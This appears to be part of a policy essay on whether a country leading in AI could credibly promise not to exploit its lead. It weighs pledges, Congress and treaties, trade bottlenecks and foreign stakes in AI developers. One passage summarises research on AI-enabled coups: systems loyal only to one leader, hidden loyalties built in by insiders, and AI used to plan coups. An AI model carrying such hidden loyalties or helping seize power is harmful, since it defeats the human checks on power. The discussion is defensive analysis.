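Reiter's argument does not apply neatly to AI. A promise of restraint keeps a state out of a war, so a state that fears fighting the wrong war might find the promise easier to accept. But a leading AI state would have its own reasons to want exceptions. It would probably insist on the right to defend itself, and might want to be able to act if a rival cheated or began to catch up. An aggressive government could later use any of these exceptions as an excuse.

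Reiter also finds that governments trying to make a threat credible prefer sinking costs to tying their hands. That preference is a problem here because sunk costs do little to restrain a dominant leader.

### Pledges about AI

The best-known joint pledge by the United States and China on military AI is narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side offered the other a way to check compliance. The promise was also easy to make because, according to Reiter, states don't give computers the power to start wars. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not let a computer begin a nuclear war.

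The statement may still be useful if it makes a shared rule harder to abandon quietly. But a leading state could fully comply with it while using AI for cyberattacks, influence operations or new conventional weapons. The statement therefore gives rivals little evidence about whether a state would keep a promise when it could gain enormously by breaking it.

Older, broader promises already cover the act that rivals fear. As Patell and Guest note, the United States pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A new pledge to apply this principle to AI would add little unless it named particular uses of AI that the leader would give up, so that others could recognise a breach.

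Google's experience suggests that companies, too, can drop public promises with little penalty. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead, a justification close to the "new information" excuse that worked so well in the 2014 survey.

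Some employees objected, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch criticised the decision. Five months later, Google was one of the four companies that received the Pentagon's AI awards. It is hard to prove that the change did not harm Google, since a company can lose staff and goodwill without anyone noticing. But Google's customers and employees could turn to competitors, and fewer people would be in a position to punish a dominant state.

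Patell and Guest suggest that developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. They think this would send a signal even if officials could get around it fairly easily. If a developer publishes its specification, outsiders can also see if it later removes the principle. But they would learn little from the public version if the armed forces used a model with different rules.

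### After the shift in power

Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise that made their country dominant, and the experiments offer little reason to disagree. In Levy and colleagues' story, the president broke the promise by intervening to help an invaded country. Respondents never learned whether the intervention worked, and nobody stood to gain a decisive advantage. If such an advantage raised the president's approval by 12 points, it would cancel the whole penalty that Levy and colleagues measured.

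Many voters might condemn an attack on another country's sovereignty, with or without a pledge. Their anger would give the government a reason for restraint, but most of it would be at the attack itself. The pledge adds only whatever extra anger people feel at the broken promise.

Foreign governments would have stronger motives to punish the leading state, but they might have no way to do so, since it might no longer need their cooperation. For example, an ally's refusal to sign the next treaty would matter only if the leading state still wanted that treaty.

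The leading state can also undo a pledge immediately, because it has nothing to rebuild. A president could abandon the pledge in a speech or break it in secret, and American voters might then wait up to two years for a national election. Regular diplomacy can help a little, because a government that stops repeating its promises gives others some warning that its aims have changed, but only if the warning comes while they can still respond.

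Patell and Guest reply that the penalty never quite falls to zero, because a leader that rules as a tyrant loses the goodwill it could have kept by outgrowing its rivals peacefully. But they think this loss alone is probably too small to make a pledge credible.

Cebul and colleagues' argument suggests a stronger version of the reply. Even a very powerful state usually wants others to obey without a fight, but they have little reason to obey if they expect punishment anyway. Saddam Hussein, for example, had little to gain from meeting American demands in 2002 and 2003 if the United States was going to remove him regardless. Cebul and colleagues also cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. If a dominant state had just broken its most important promise, weaker countries might resist every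 new demand because they expected another to follow.

This gives the leader a reason to keep its bargains with countries that have already given in, but no reason to leave them alone in the first place. The argument also depends on resistance being able to hurt the leader, and a leader that could defeat its rivals with almost no losses might not care whether they resisted.

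## The view that laws and constitutions bind

A president can drop a pledge alone but needs other people's consent to change a law. A leading state might therefore bind itself by dividing power at home. If several institutions had to agree before the state could exploit its lead, a more aggressive president would have to persuade the others first.

### Parliament and the king's debts

In the standard example, James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back. They had little hope of winning in court, because the Crown sometimes dismissed judges who ruled against it.

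A king who hoped to borrow again had some reason to repay, but North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that concern for his reputation was not enough to bind him. A king fighting for survival cared little about future loans. Kings also turned on their lenders once they found richer ones. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A dominant AI state would be in a similar position if it no longer needed the countries it had made promises to.

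After James II lost the throne to William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament barred the Crown from raising taxes or changing the terms of a loan without parliamentary consent, and from dismissing judges at will. Parliament represented the kind of wealthy people who lent to the Crown, so lenders in effect gained a veto over default. North and Weingast think the arrangement lasted because the English had already dethroned two kings and might do it again, and because Parliament gave the new king enough tax revenue that he had less reason to cheat.

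Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, when it roughly equaled the country's annual output. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

The fall in interest rates is less impressive than it looks. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than states that protected property less well. Stasavage adds that the government's credibility rose and fell with party control of Parliament, so the new constitution did not make that credibility permanent.

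Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less, because a higher rate would give him even more reason to default. England had no long-term debt before 1693 and £29.6 million by 1715. The cost of that debt fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699.

Even by Cox's figures, lenders took several years to gain confidence, and they could start with small sums and see what happened. A rival facing a leading AI state might have to trust new laws before anyone had tested them. If AI advances as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the rival would not have four decades to wait.

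Cox also has a different explanation of what restrained the king. Threatening to dethrone him was dangerous and clumsy, so Parliament relied on granting taxes for short periods. Cox estimates that the taxes it could let expire made up about 7 percent of James II's annual revenue and 69 percent of William and Mary's. Parliament also banned standing armies without its consent. A king who meant to crush it would have had to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise. Congress could copy this by making the funding and legal authority for military AI programmes expire every few months unless it renews them.

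But the English arrangement protected people who had representatives in Parliament, and a foreign rival has none in Congress. Binding itself to its creditors also made England more dangerous to France, its great rival in the 1690s, because it could borrow more. North and Weingast think this new borrowing played a critical part in defeating France.

### Restraint after a victory

Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that a dominant state can also reassure foreigners by joining institutions that limit it. A state that wins a major war suddenly has much more power. It can dominate the others, go home, or try to build an order that they will accept for a long time. The last choice works only if weaker states stop fearing that it will dominate or abandon them. In 1945 the United States could have dominated world politics, but over the next few years it led the founding of the United Nations,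 NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions.

Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, which he says serves to "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner can't do whatever it likes and may lose the next one. He thinks democracies are better at making this kind of international bargain because the institutions that join them together are harder to undo.

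Ikenberry also expects the bargain to be easier when the gap in power is larger, because a very strong state can more easily give up immediate gains for a lasting order, and weak states have more to fear without one. Pessimists about AI expect a larger gap to make the bargain harder. The disagreement is mostly about whether the leader will still need other states' willing acceptance. Ikenberry assumes the leader seeks that acceptance because it expects to need it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need it.

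Ikenberry's most relevant case is the end of the Cold War, because it involves a rival outside the order. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because the institutions by which Western states had bound themselves made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Russian governments have since complained that the West did exploit that weakness by expanding NATO.

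Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions can bind a powerful state. Glaser (2019) argues that such a state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. He also objects that theories of the liberal order concern relations among its members, and so explain little about how those members treat outsiders such as China. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of why victors hold back, but doubts that NATO or the World Trade Organization effectively limits its strongest member.

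The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without explicit authorisation from the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, two of its NATO allies. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisited the theory in light of that war and the rise of China. One invasion doesn't show that institutions never restrain the United States, since nobody can count the wars they prevented, but a rival would still consider Iraq when deciding whether to rely on them.

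### What Congress could enact

Patell and Guest suggest several American laws and policies, most of them meant to make it harder for a president to exploit an AI lead alone or in secret. They are most concerned with a first strike, meaning an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Officials have found ways around these rules. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018, government lawyers argued that strikes on Syria were too limited to count as war under the Constitution. The Trump administration said in 2025 that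 it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme. It defended those strikes partly as protecting another country, and Patell and Guest note that a president could defend exploiting an AI lead in the same way.

Proponents of legal constraints want a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Members could then object, and a president who overrode them would probably face more public anger than one who broke a pledge. Some bills would also give Congress more authority over the decision itself.

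Such a law could miss AI-directed attacks if it is poorly worded. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations that involved "members of the armed forces" and that lasted more than a week or were expected to by the president. An attack by AI-directed drones or cyberweapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Congress could fix this by defining an attack by the damage it does, but it would be harder to make a president consult hundreds of politicians about a plan that depends on surprise.

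A president could also exploit the lead through covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it starts, but there are three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.
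- The president can skip advance notice altogether and explain later "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed.
- After 180 days, the president can keep the full committees uninformed by stating that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest replacing "timely" with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day extension, and informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation amounts to a use of force.

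New AI-derived weapons would probably start in special access programs, which the Pentagon uses to protect its most sensitive secrets. For some of these programs, the defense secretary can waive normal reporting, so only a few senior members of Congress and their staff learn about them. Patell and Guest propose ending such waivers for AI-derived weapons. The Pentagon could do this by changing its own policy, but a law would be harder to reverse. They also want the Pentagon to declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

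They admit that these reforms could backfire, since a rival might take a new rule about AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. The closed briefings also do little for anyone abroad. Members of Congress can't repeat what they hear, so better notice to Congress could restrain a president without a rival knowing.

### How quickly a law can disappear

Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but that does not necessarily make it more binding than an ordinary law, because the Constitution does not say who can end a treaty. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without settling whether Carter had that power, and later presidents have also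 ended treaties on their own authority.

President Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Barack Obama had never submitted that deal to the Senate. The Senate had approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5, but Trump left that too, in 2019. The administration had a stronger justification this time, because it had accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. But approving the treaty had not given the Senate any say over leaving it.

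Congress has tried to restrict such exits. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration began its withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from taking the United States out of NATO without the support of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. It is unclear whether the courts would enforce the 2023 law.

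Congress can also repeal its own restraints, and it can act quickly when frightened. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised the use of force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It could remove limits on military AI just as quickly after a serious attack, or after a president claimed that one was coming.

A constitutional amendment would be much harder to undo, because repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. Most proposed amendments fail, so a rival could reasonably hope that this one would last for decades. But the process can be quick when support is broad enough. The states took about 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. A leader would also need the same majorities to adopt a limit on its own power in the first place.

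Emergency powers let a president avoid some limits without repealing anything. In 2019, Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused to provide all the money he wanted. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the House failed to override him. An emergency that a president wants to keep therefore continues unless two-thirds of each house votes to end it. William III's taxes, by contrast, stopped unless Parliament renewed them. Limits on military AI would be stronger if permission expired in the same way unless Congress renewed it.

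### What a one-party state could offer

A one-party state has fewer institutions that can refuse the leadership. In 2018, China's legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The Communist Party controls the armed forces and directs the courts, so nobody outside the party could enforce a Chinese law restraining its leaders' use of AI.

Such a state might change its policies less often, however. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, whereas the United States left the Iran deal less than three years after agreeing to it. A rival that worries mainly about American elections might find China's consistency somewhat reassuring. But China has never been in a position to win a nuclear war by striking first, so keeping the promise has not yet required it to give up much.

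The history of public debt also suggests that power without domestic checks can sometimes inspire trust. In the early 1690s, the absolute monarchies of France and Austria could borrow at 5 to 6 percent while England was still paying 10 percent on short-term loans. Cox explains that kings on the continent controlled their own taxes, so lenders knew the kings could raise the money. This does not help a leading AI state much, because its rivals already know it can keep a promise of restraint but doubt it will want to. A leading state under one-party rule would probably have to offer something that foreigners could hold or inspect themselves.

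### When soldiers and officials are replaceable

Every legal limit depends on people who will act on it. North and Weingast think the revolt that grew into the English Civil War would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army. By 1688, James II had one, but important officers deserted to William. Obedient machines would have given Charles I the army he lacked, and they would not have deserted James II.

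Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this old check on power. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a small group could seize and hold power without their cooperation. Heads of government might deploy systems loyal only to themselves, or someone at an AI company might build in a loyalty that nobody else detected. A few people with sole access to the best systems could also use them to plan a coup and carry out cyberattacks.

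This is a serious problem for legal commitments, because a president would not need to repeal a law that nobody could enforce. The AI systems that gave the country its lead might also weaken Congress's control over money. Before 1688, the Crown could evade legal limits as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue. Similarly, a government whose AI systems produced great wealth might depend less on taxes that Congress had to approve.

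It would probably not happen all at once. AI systems still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and maintain weapons, and those people could refuse to help with an obvious coup. But an attack on a foreign country may need fewer people, and many of them may think it lawful or even patriotic.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to make rules about whom their AI systems may obey before those systems become essential. Under these rules, no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup, the armed forces would buy systems from several suppliers, and government AI could not serve partisan interests. Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the rules that government models follow, with audits whenever someone removes a safeguard and strict limits on who can use the altered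 model.

AI could also strengthen existing checks. A congressional committee has few staff with the clearances and technical knowledge to examine secret weapons programmes. If it had AI systems as capable as the president's, it could examine far more programmes and notice sooner when an agency was breaking the law. The president would have to share the systems and the secret records, so Congress would need to secure that access while it still had leverage.

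These rules would most reassure a rival that feared a president acting alone. They would not stop a president and Congress who agreed to exploit the lead. American courts generally let a new statute override an older treaty, so Congress and the president could authorise an attack under domestic law even if it violated the UN Charter. An AI system designed to follow American law would then have no legal reason to refuse.

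## The view that economic interdependence restrains the leader

A foreign rival may sell the leader something that the leader can't do without. Liberal theorists of international relations think this kind of dependence keeps the peace. When two countries trade heavily, both have a reason to avoid war because they would lose suppliers, customers and investments. If a leading AI state exploited its lead, the penalty would be lost trade.

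Realists, by contrast, regard dependence on foreigners as a weakness that a state may go to war to escape. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on this debate, finds considerable evidence on both sides.

### Angell, 1914 and the capitalist peace

The journalist Norman Angell made the liberal case famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because a modern country's wealth lay in credit and contracts that an invading army would destroy. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks too.

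Four years later, Europe went to war. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers, and Lloyd's of London insured many German merchant ships and expected to pay out if the Royal Navy sank them. Angell had called war futile, not impossible, and the war did impoverish the countries that fought it. But a penalty restrains a government only if the government considers it before acting.

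Gartzke and Lupu (2012) defend the view that trade discourages war. They argue that the First World War began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose economies were less closely linked than those of the western powers, and that alliances then pulled the others in. This is a fair defence of trade in general, but it is less reassuring for the AI case, because Germany had a great deal to lose and still took the risk.

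The best-known statistical evidence comes from Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), which compared pairs of states in the decades after 1950. Economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign policy interests were associated with fewer military disputes. Once Gartzke controlled for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Other scholars dispute that last result.

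Gartzke argues that rich countries gain little by seizing land, because their wealth comes from skills and ideas that an army can't carry off. He also argues that where capital moves freely, a government that threatens war frightens investors away, and its willingness to accept that loss shows its opponents how serious it is.

Advanced AI could weaken the first part of this argument. If AI systems do most skilled work, the scarce resources will be land, energy and minerals, which an army can seize. Gartzke also found that wealth makes states less likely to fight their neighbours but better able to fight far from home. A leading AI state could threaten another country's sovereignty without wanting any of its territory.

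### What states expect from future trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tries to reconcile liberals and realists by looking at what governments expect. A state that depends on trade stays peaceful while it expects the trade to continue. War becomes more attractive if it expects to lose the trade and grow weaker as a result. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) discuss the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, and Copeland replies.

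Copeland measures dependence by what a state would lose if trade stopped. Suppose its output is 107 with trade and would have been 100 if it had never traded. After a cutoff, output would fall to 95, because its industries have come to rely on foreign supplies. Its dependence is therefore 12, which rivals could not work out from trade statistics alone. A leading state could keep buying as much as before while it stockpiled supplies and built spare factories, and its rivals might not notice that a cutoff would now do it much less harm.

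Japan in 1941 is Copeland's most striking case. After the United States cut off its oil, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that President Franklin Roosevelt would not give way. Copeland thinks Roosevelt held firm because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was needed in the war against Hitler.

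Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and claims that about 87 percent of the relevant cases support the theory. Fordham, one of the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, objects that this sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out pairs of powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so it probably understates how often trade prevents conflict. Fordham also suspects that domestic politics mattered more in Japan than Copeland allows, because assassinations had helped leave uncompromising men in charge.

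Despite these flaws, the argument fits AI uncomfortably well. A leader that expects to become self-sufficient has little future trade to protect, and a rival that expects to lose access to chips has a reason to act early. American export controls on AI chips lead China to expect that loss.

Trade could also help restrain the rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make waiting more attractive than attacking. This works best if the rival expects the leader to keep sharing after it no longer needs anything in return, which brings back the original commitment problem.

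### Which side needs the exchange more

Trade restrains the side that would suffer more from losing it. Hirschman (1945), in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, showed how a large country can exploit this. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have severely damaged Bulgaria and done little harm to Germany, so it gave Germany power over Bulgaria and hardly restrained Germany.

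In 1978, Hirschman criticised his earlier book for ignoring how such an imbalance creates forces that weaken it. The smaller country gives the relationship far more attention than the larger one does, so it may work harder to escape. That is some comfort to weaker states, though escaping takes time and requires another partner.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, add that the size of a country's trade can matter less than its place in a network. Payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it threatened to penalise foreign firms, even those with no presence in America. The threat worked largely because those firms needed the American-centred financial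 system.

Liberal scholars had expected such networks to spread power and leave everyone mutually vulnerable. Farrell and Newman find that they instead create lasting imbalances, though there are limits on how states can exploit them. The United States, for example, could use its position in internet communications to spy on other states but lacked the domestic institutions to cut them off. A leading AI state might face fewer such limits if much of the world ran on its models, and interdependence would then give others a reason to fear it.

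### Who holds the bottlenecks in AI

If the United States is the leader, it depends on foreigners for several things that are hard to replace. The times below are rough estimates for an urgent, well-funded effort, based on how long similar projects have taken.

| What the leader needs | Who supplies it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only commercial maker | About 10 years |
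| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | 3–4 years for one plant, 7 or more for most of the output |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | 3–5 years |
| Refined rare earths and magnets | China, with about nine-tenths of the world's supply | 3–5 years for urgent needs, more than 10 for most needs |

ASML sold fewer than 50 EUV machines in 2025. It built its first prototype in 2001, but factories did not use the technology to make commercial chips until 2019. A determined imitator could move faster. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype in Shenzhen, and that people close to the project thought it might produce usable chips by 2030. The United States would have a head start on China, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego already makes the machines' light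 sources.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. It opened with a process about two years older than the company's most advanced one, and its first AI chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, so American dependence on Taiwan should fall during the next decade but will not end soon.

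China restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90 percent of its supply from China. More than ten years of stockpiling, recycling and investment in foreign mines reduced that share to about 60 percent. But a leader could give priority to data centres and weapons, which use much less of these minerals than the car industry does, and let other buyers go short.

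Energy gives foreigners less leverage over the United States, which exports more of it than it imports. But the country buys many of its large power transformers abroad, and the wait for one can be more than two years. Foreign customers matter more, since companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet earn about half of their revenue outside the country. China would have different weaknesses if it became the leader. It controls the minerals but imports most of its oil and cannot buy EUV machines.

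### How both sides use dependence and try to escape it

China's rare earth controls in 2025 showed how much disruption a supply bottleneck can cause. In April, after new American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann 2025) reports that within weeks purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies. In May, Ford had to stop work at its Chicago plant, according to *Mutually assured recession*, by the asset manager Evli. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent before the two governments agreed a truce, and Evli attributes the truce to the scale of the economic damage.

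In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, covering for the first time foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It suspended the controls for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported an extension of only two months, to 10 January 2027. Like the short-term taxes that Parliament granted William III, a short suspension forces the other side to keep coming back to bargain.

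China has kept some controls in place throughout. The April licensing rules still apply (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still bars American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

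This is good evidence that a state can resist a stronger one by controlling something the stronger state needs. The political scientist Farrell described the result as a more delicate stage of mutual interdependence. But using a bottleneck gives the other side a reason to remove it. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a second, much larger magnet factory in 2028.

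China is also trying to limit what others can learn from its AI. On 16 October 2026, it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind AI agents used in defence and large models trained on key sensitive national data. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

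*China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft's controls on large models would not cover some digital services. Foreigners could therefore keep using Chinese AI services while finding it harder to get what they need to build their own. Whatever China intends, an arrangement like this makes customers dependent on the supplier, much as Bulgaria depended on Germany.

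### A penalty of 3 percent

Suppose the leader would lose trade worth 3 percent of its output if it exploited its lead. That is a generous figure for the United States and China, whose goods trade with each other in 2024, imports and exports combined, was worth about 2 percent of American output.

If a break in trade shrank the leader's economy by about 3 percent, the economy would take about a year and a half to recover at 2 percent annual growth. Voters would notice, and the government might lose an election. At 20 percent growth, which some economists think advanced AI could bring, the economy would recover in about two months.

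The penalty shrinks further if the trade does not grow with the leader's economy. Suppose output starts at 100 and the trade is worth a constant 3. After ten years of 2 percent annual growth, output is 122 and the trade is worth about 2.5 percent of it. If output instead grows 20 percent a year, it reaches 619 and the trade is worth less than half a percent of it.

Even the full 3 percent is a weak restraint on a leader that could take everything. In the earlier example, the leader's future was worth 20, and it would keep its word only if breaking it meant losing more than 8.4. A permanent 3 percent loss of output comes to 0.6, about one-fourteenth of that amount.

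But the calculation treats every import as equally important. If the lost goods include the chips and machines behind the leader's growth, the damage is far larger than their price. Suppose a cutoff reduces annual growth from 20 percent to 10 percent. After five years, output that started at 100 is 161 instead of 249, a loss of 35 percent. A supplier therefore has much power over a fast-growing leader only if it sells something that growth depends on.

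### What AI can replace

AI will probably remove some kinds of dependence quickly, starting with skilled labour. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. A leader whose AI systems did most of the research could manage without these researchers. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. That would include much of chip design and software, and the accounting and customer support that rich countries buy from abroad.

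Physical bottlenecks should last longer. AI can help design a lithography machine, but somebody still has to polish the mirrors, assemble tens of thousands of parts and find out why the first version fails. Chip factories, mines and refineries also take years to build. Precision machine tools are a particular problem, because a country needs them to make the equipment for all these industries. China, Japan and Germany are the largest producers.

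These delays could shrink. Part of the time needed to open a mine is spent on permits and lawsuits, which a frightened government could cut short. AI might also find magnets that need no rare earths, or run robots that build factories around the clock. If such advances halved every delay in the table, the leader would still need about five years to replace ASML. That may be long enough to matter, since the pessimists expect the decisive change to take months or a few years.

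### A bottleneck during the build-up

The best reply to the pessimists is that a chip bottleneck may constrain the leader most when restraint is most useful, because a leader racing to expand needs new chips continually. If its stock of AI chips doubles every year, a one-year halt in deliveries leaves it with half of what it had planned, and a two-year halt leaves it with a quarter. Suppliers could impose this penalty before the leader had overwhelming power, and the size of the penalty would not depend on how rich the leader expected to become.

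This can reassure a rival only if someone is willing to stop the deliveries. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all rely on American protection, and ASML relies on American parts. So far the Dutch have used their position to help the United States by refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. China could interrupt Taiwan's exports itself with a blockade or missiles, but that would risk the war that commitments are meant to prevent. China could also withhold minerals, but that would hurt American carmakers long before it stopped American AI.

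The leader might also try to seize the chip factories it depends on. That would be difficult, because the factories need skilled staff and constant foreign supplies. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But a leader that already had enough chips could do without the factories.

A bottleneck is therefore useful mainly for bargaining during the build-up. If the leader needs six years to replace its foreign machines and four years to gain a decisive advantage, its suppliers have leverage throughout those four years. They could deliver only a few months' supplies at a time and make each delivery conditional on the leader accepting inspectors or giving up a dangerous capability. Stopping deliveries after the leader has gained its advantage would slow its growth, but it would still have every chip it had already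 installed.

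## Foreign ownership stakes in AI developers

If foreigners owned part of the companies that build the leader's AI, they would have a claim to part of the gains for as long as those companies existed. A chip supplier, by contrast, loses much of its leverage once the leader has enough chips. Foreign shareholders might also get a say in how the companies use their systems.

A foreign owner's influence over an AI developer depends on the kind of share it holds. An ordinary share is a claim on profits and usually carries votes, mainly to elect directors and approve mergers. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat, which lets it see confidential plans and vote on them, or just the right to receive regular information. The most powerful kind is a golden share, whose owner can veto certain decisions however everyone else votes. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American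 government took a golden share that lets the president block some plant closures. A foreign government with a similar share in an AI developer could in theory veto the sale of a dangerous system to the leading state's armed forces, which it could not do with a stake that only paid dividends.

### Who owns what in late 2026

Foreign investors, several of them state-owned, hold stakes in all three of the American developers below, but none of them controls a board.

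| Developer | Main foreign investors | Who picks the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority, TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | The founders can elect three and an independent trust elects four |
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan), MGX | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |

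Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it listed its shares in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power. A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote but no profits. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry profits and split the remaining votes. Class N shares carry profits but almost no voting rights, and most of their owners are business partners. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

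Even the largest outside investors have little formal power under these rules. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, and that both hold Class N shares. A foreign government that bought a fifth of the Class A shares would have about 10 percent of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote all other shareholders combined. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

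The state-owned investors bought their stakes mainly in private funding rounds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the American firm Coatue (GIC 2026). According to a later GIC statement (2026), it also co-led the next round, and Temasek and MGX were significant investors. Zawya reported that Qatar's fund joined three rounds between September 2025 and May 2026.

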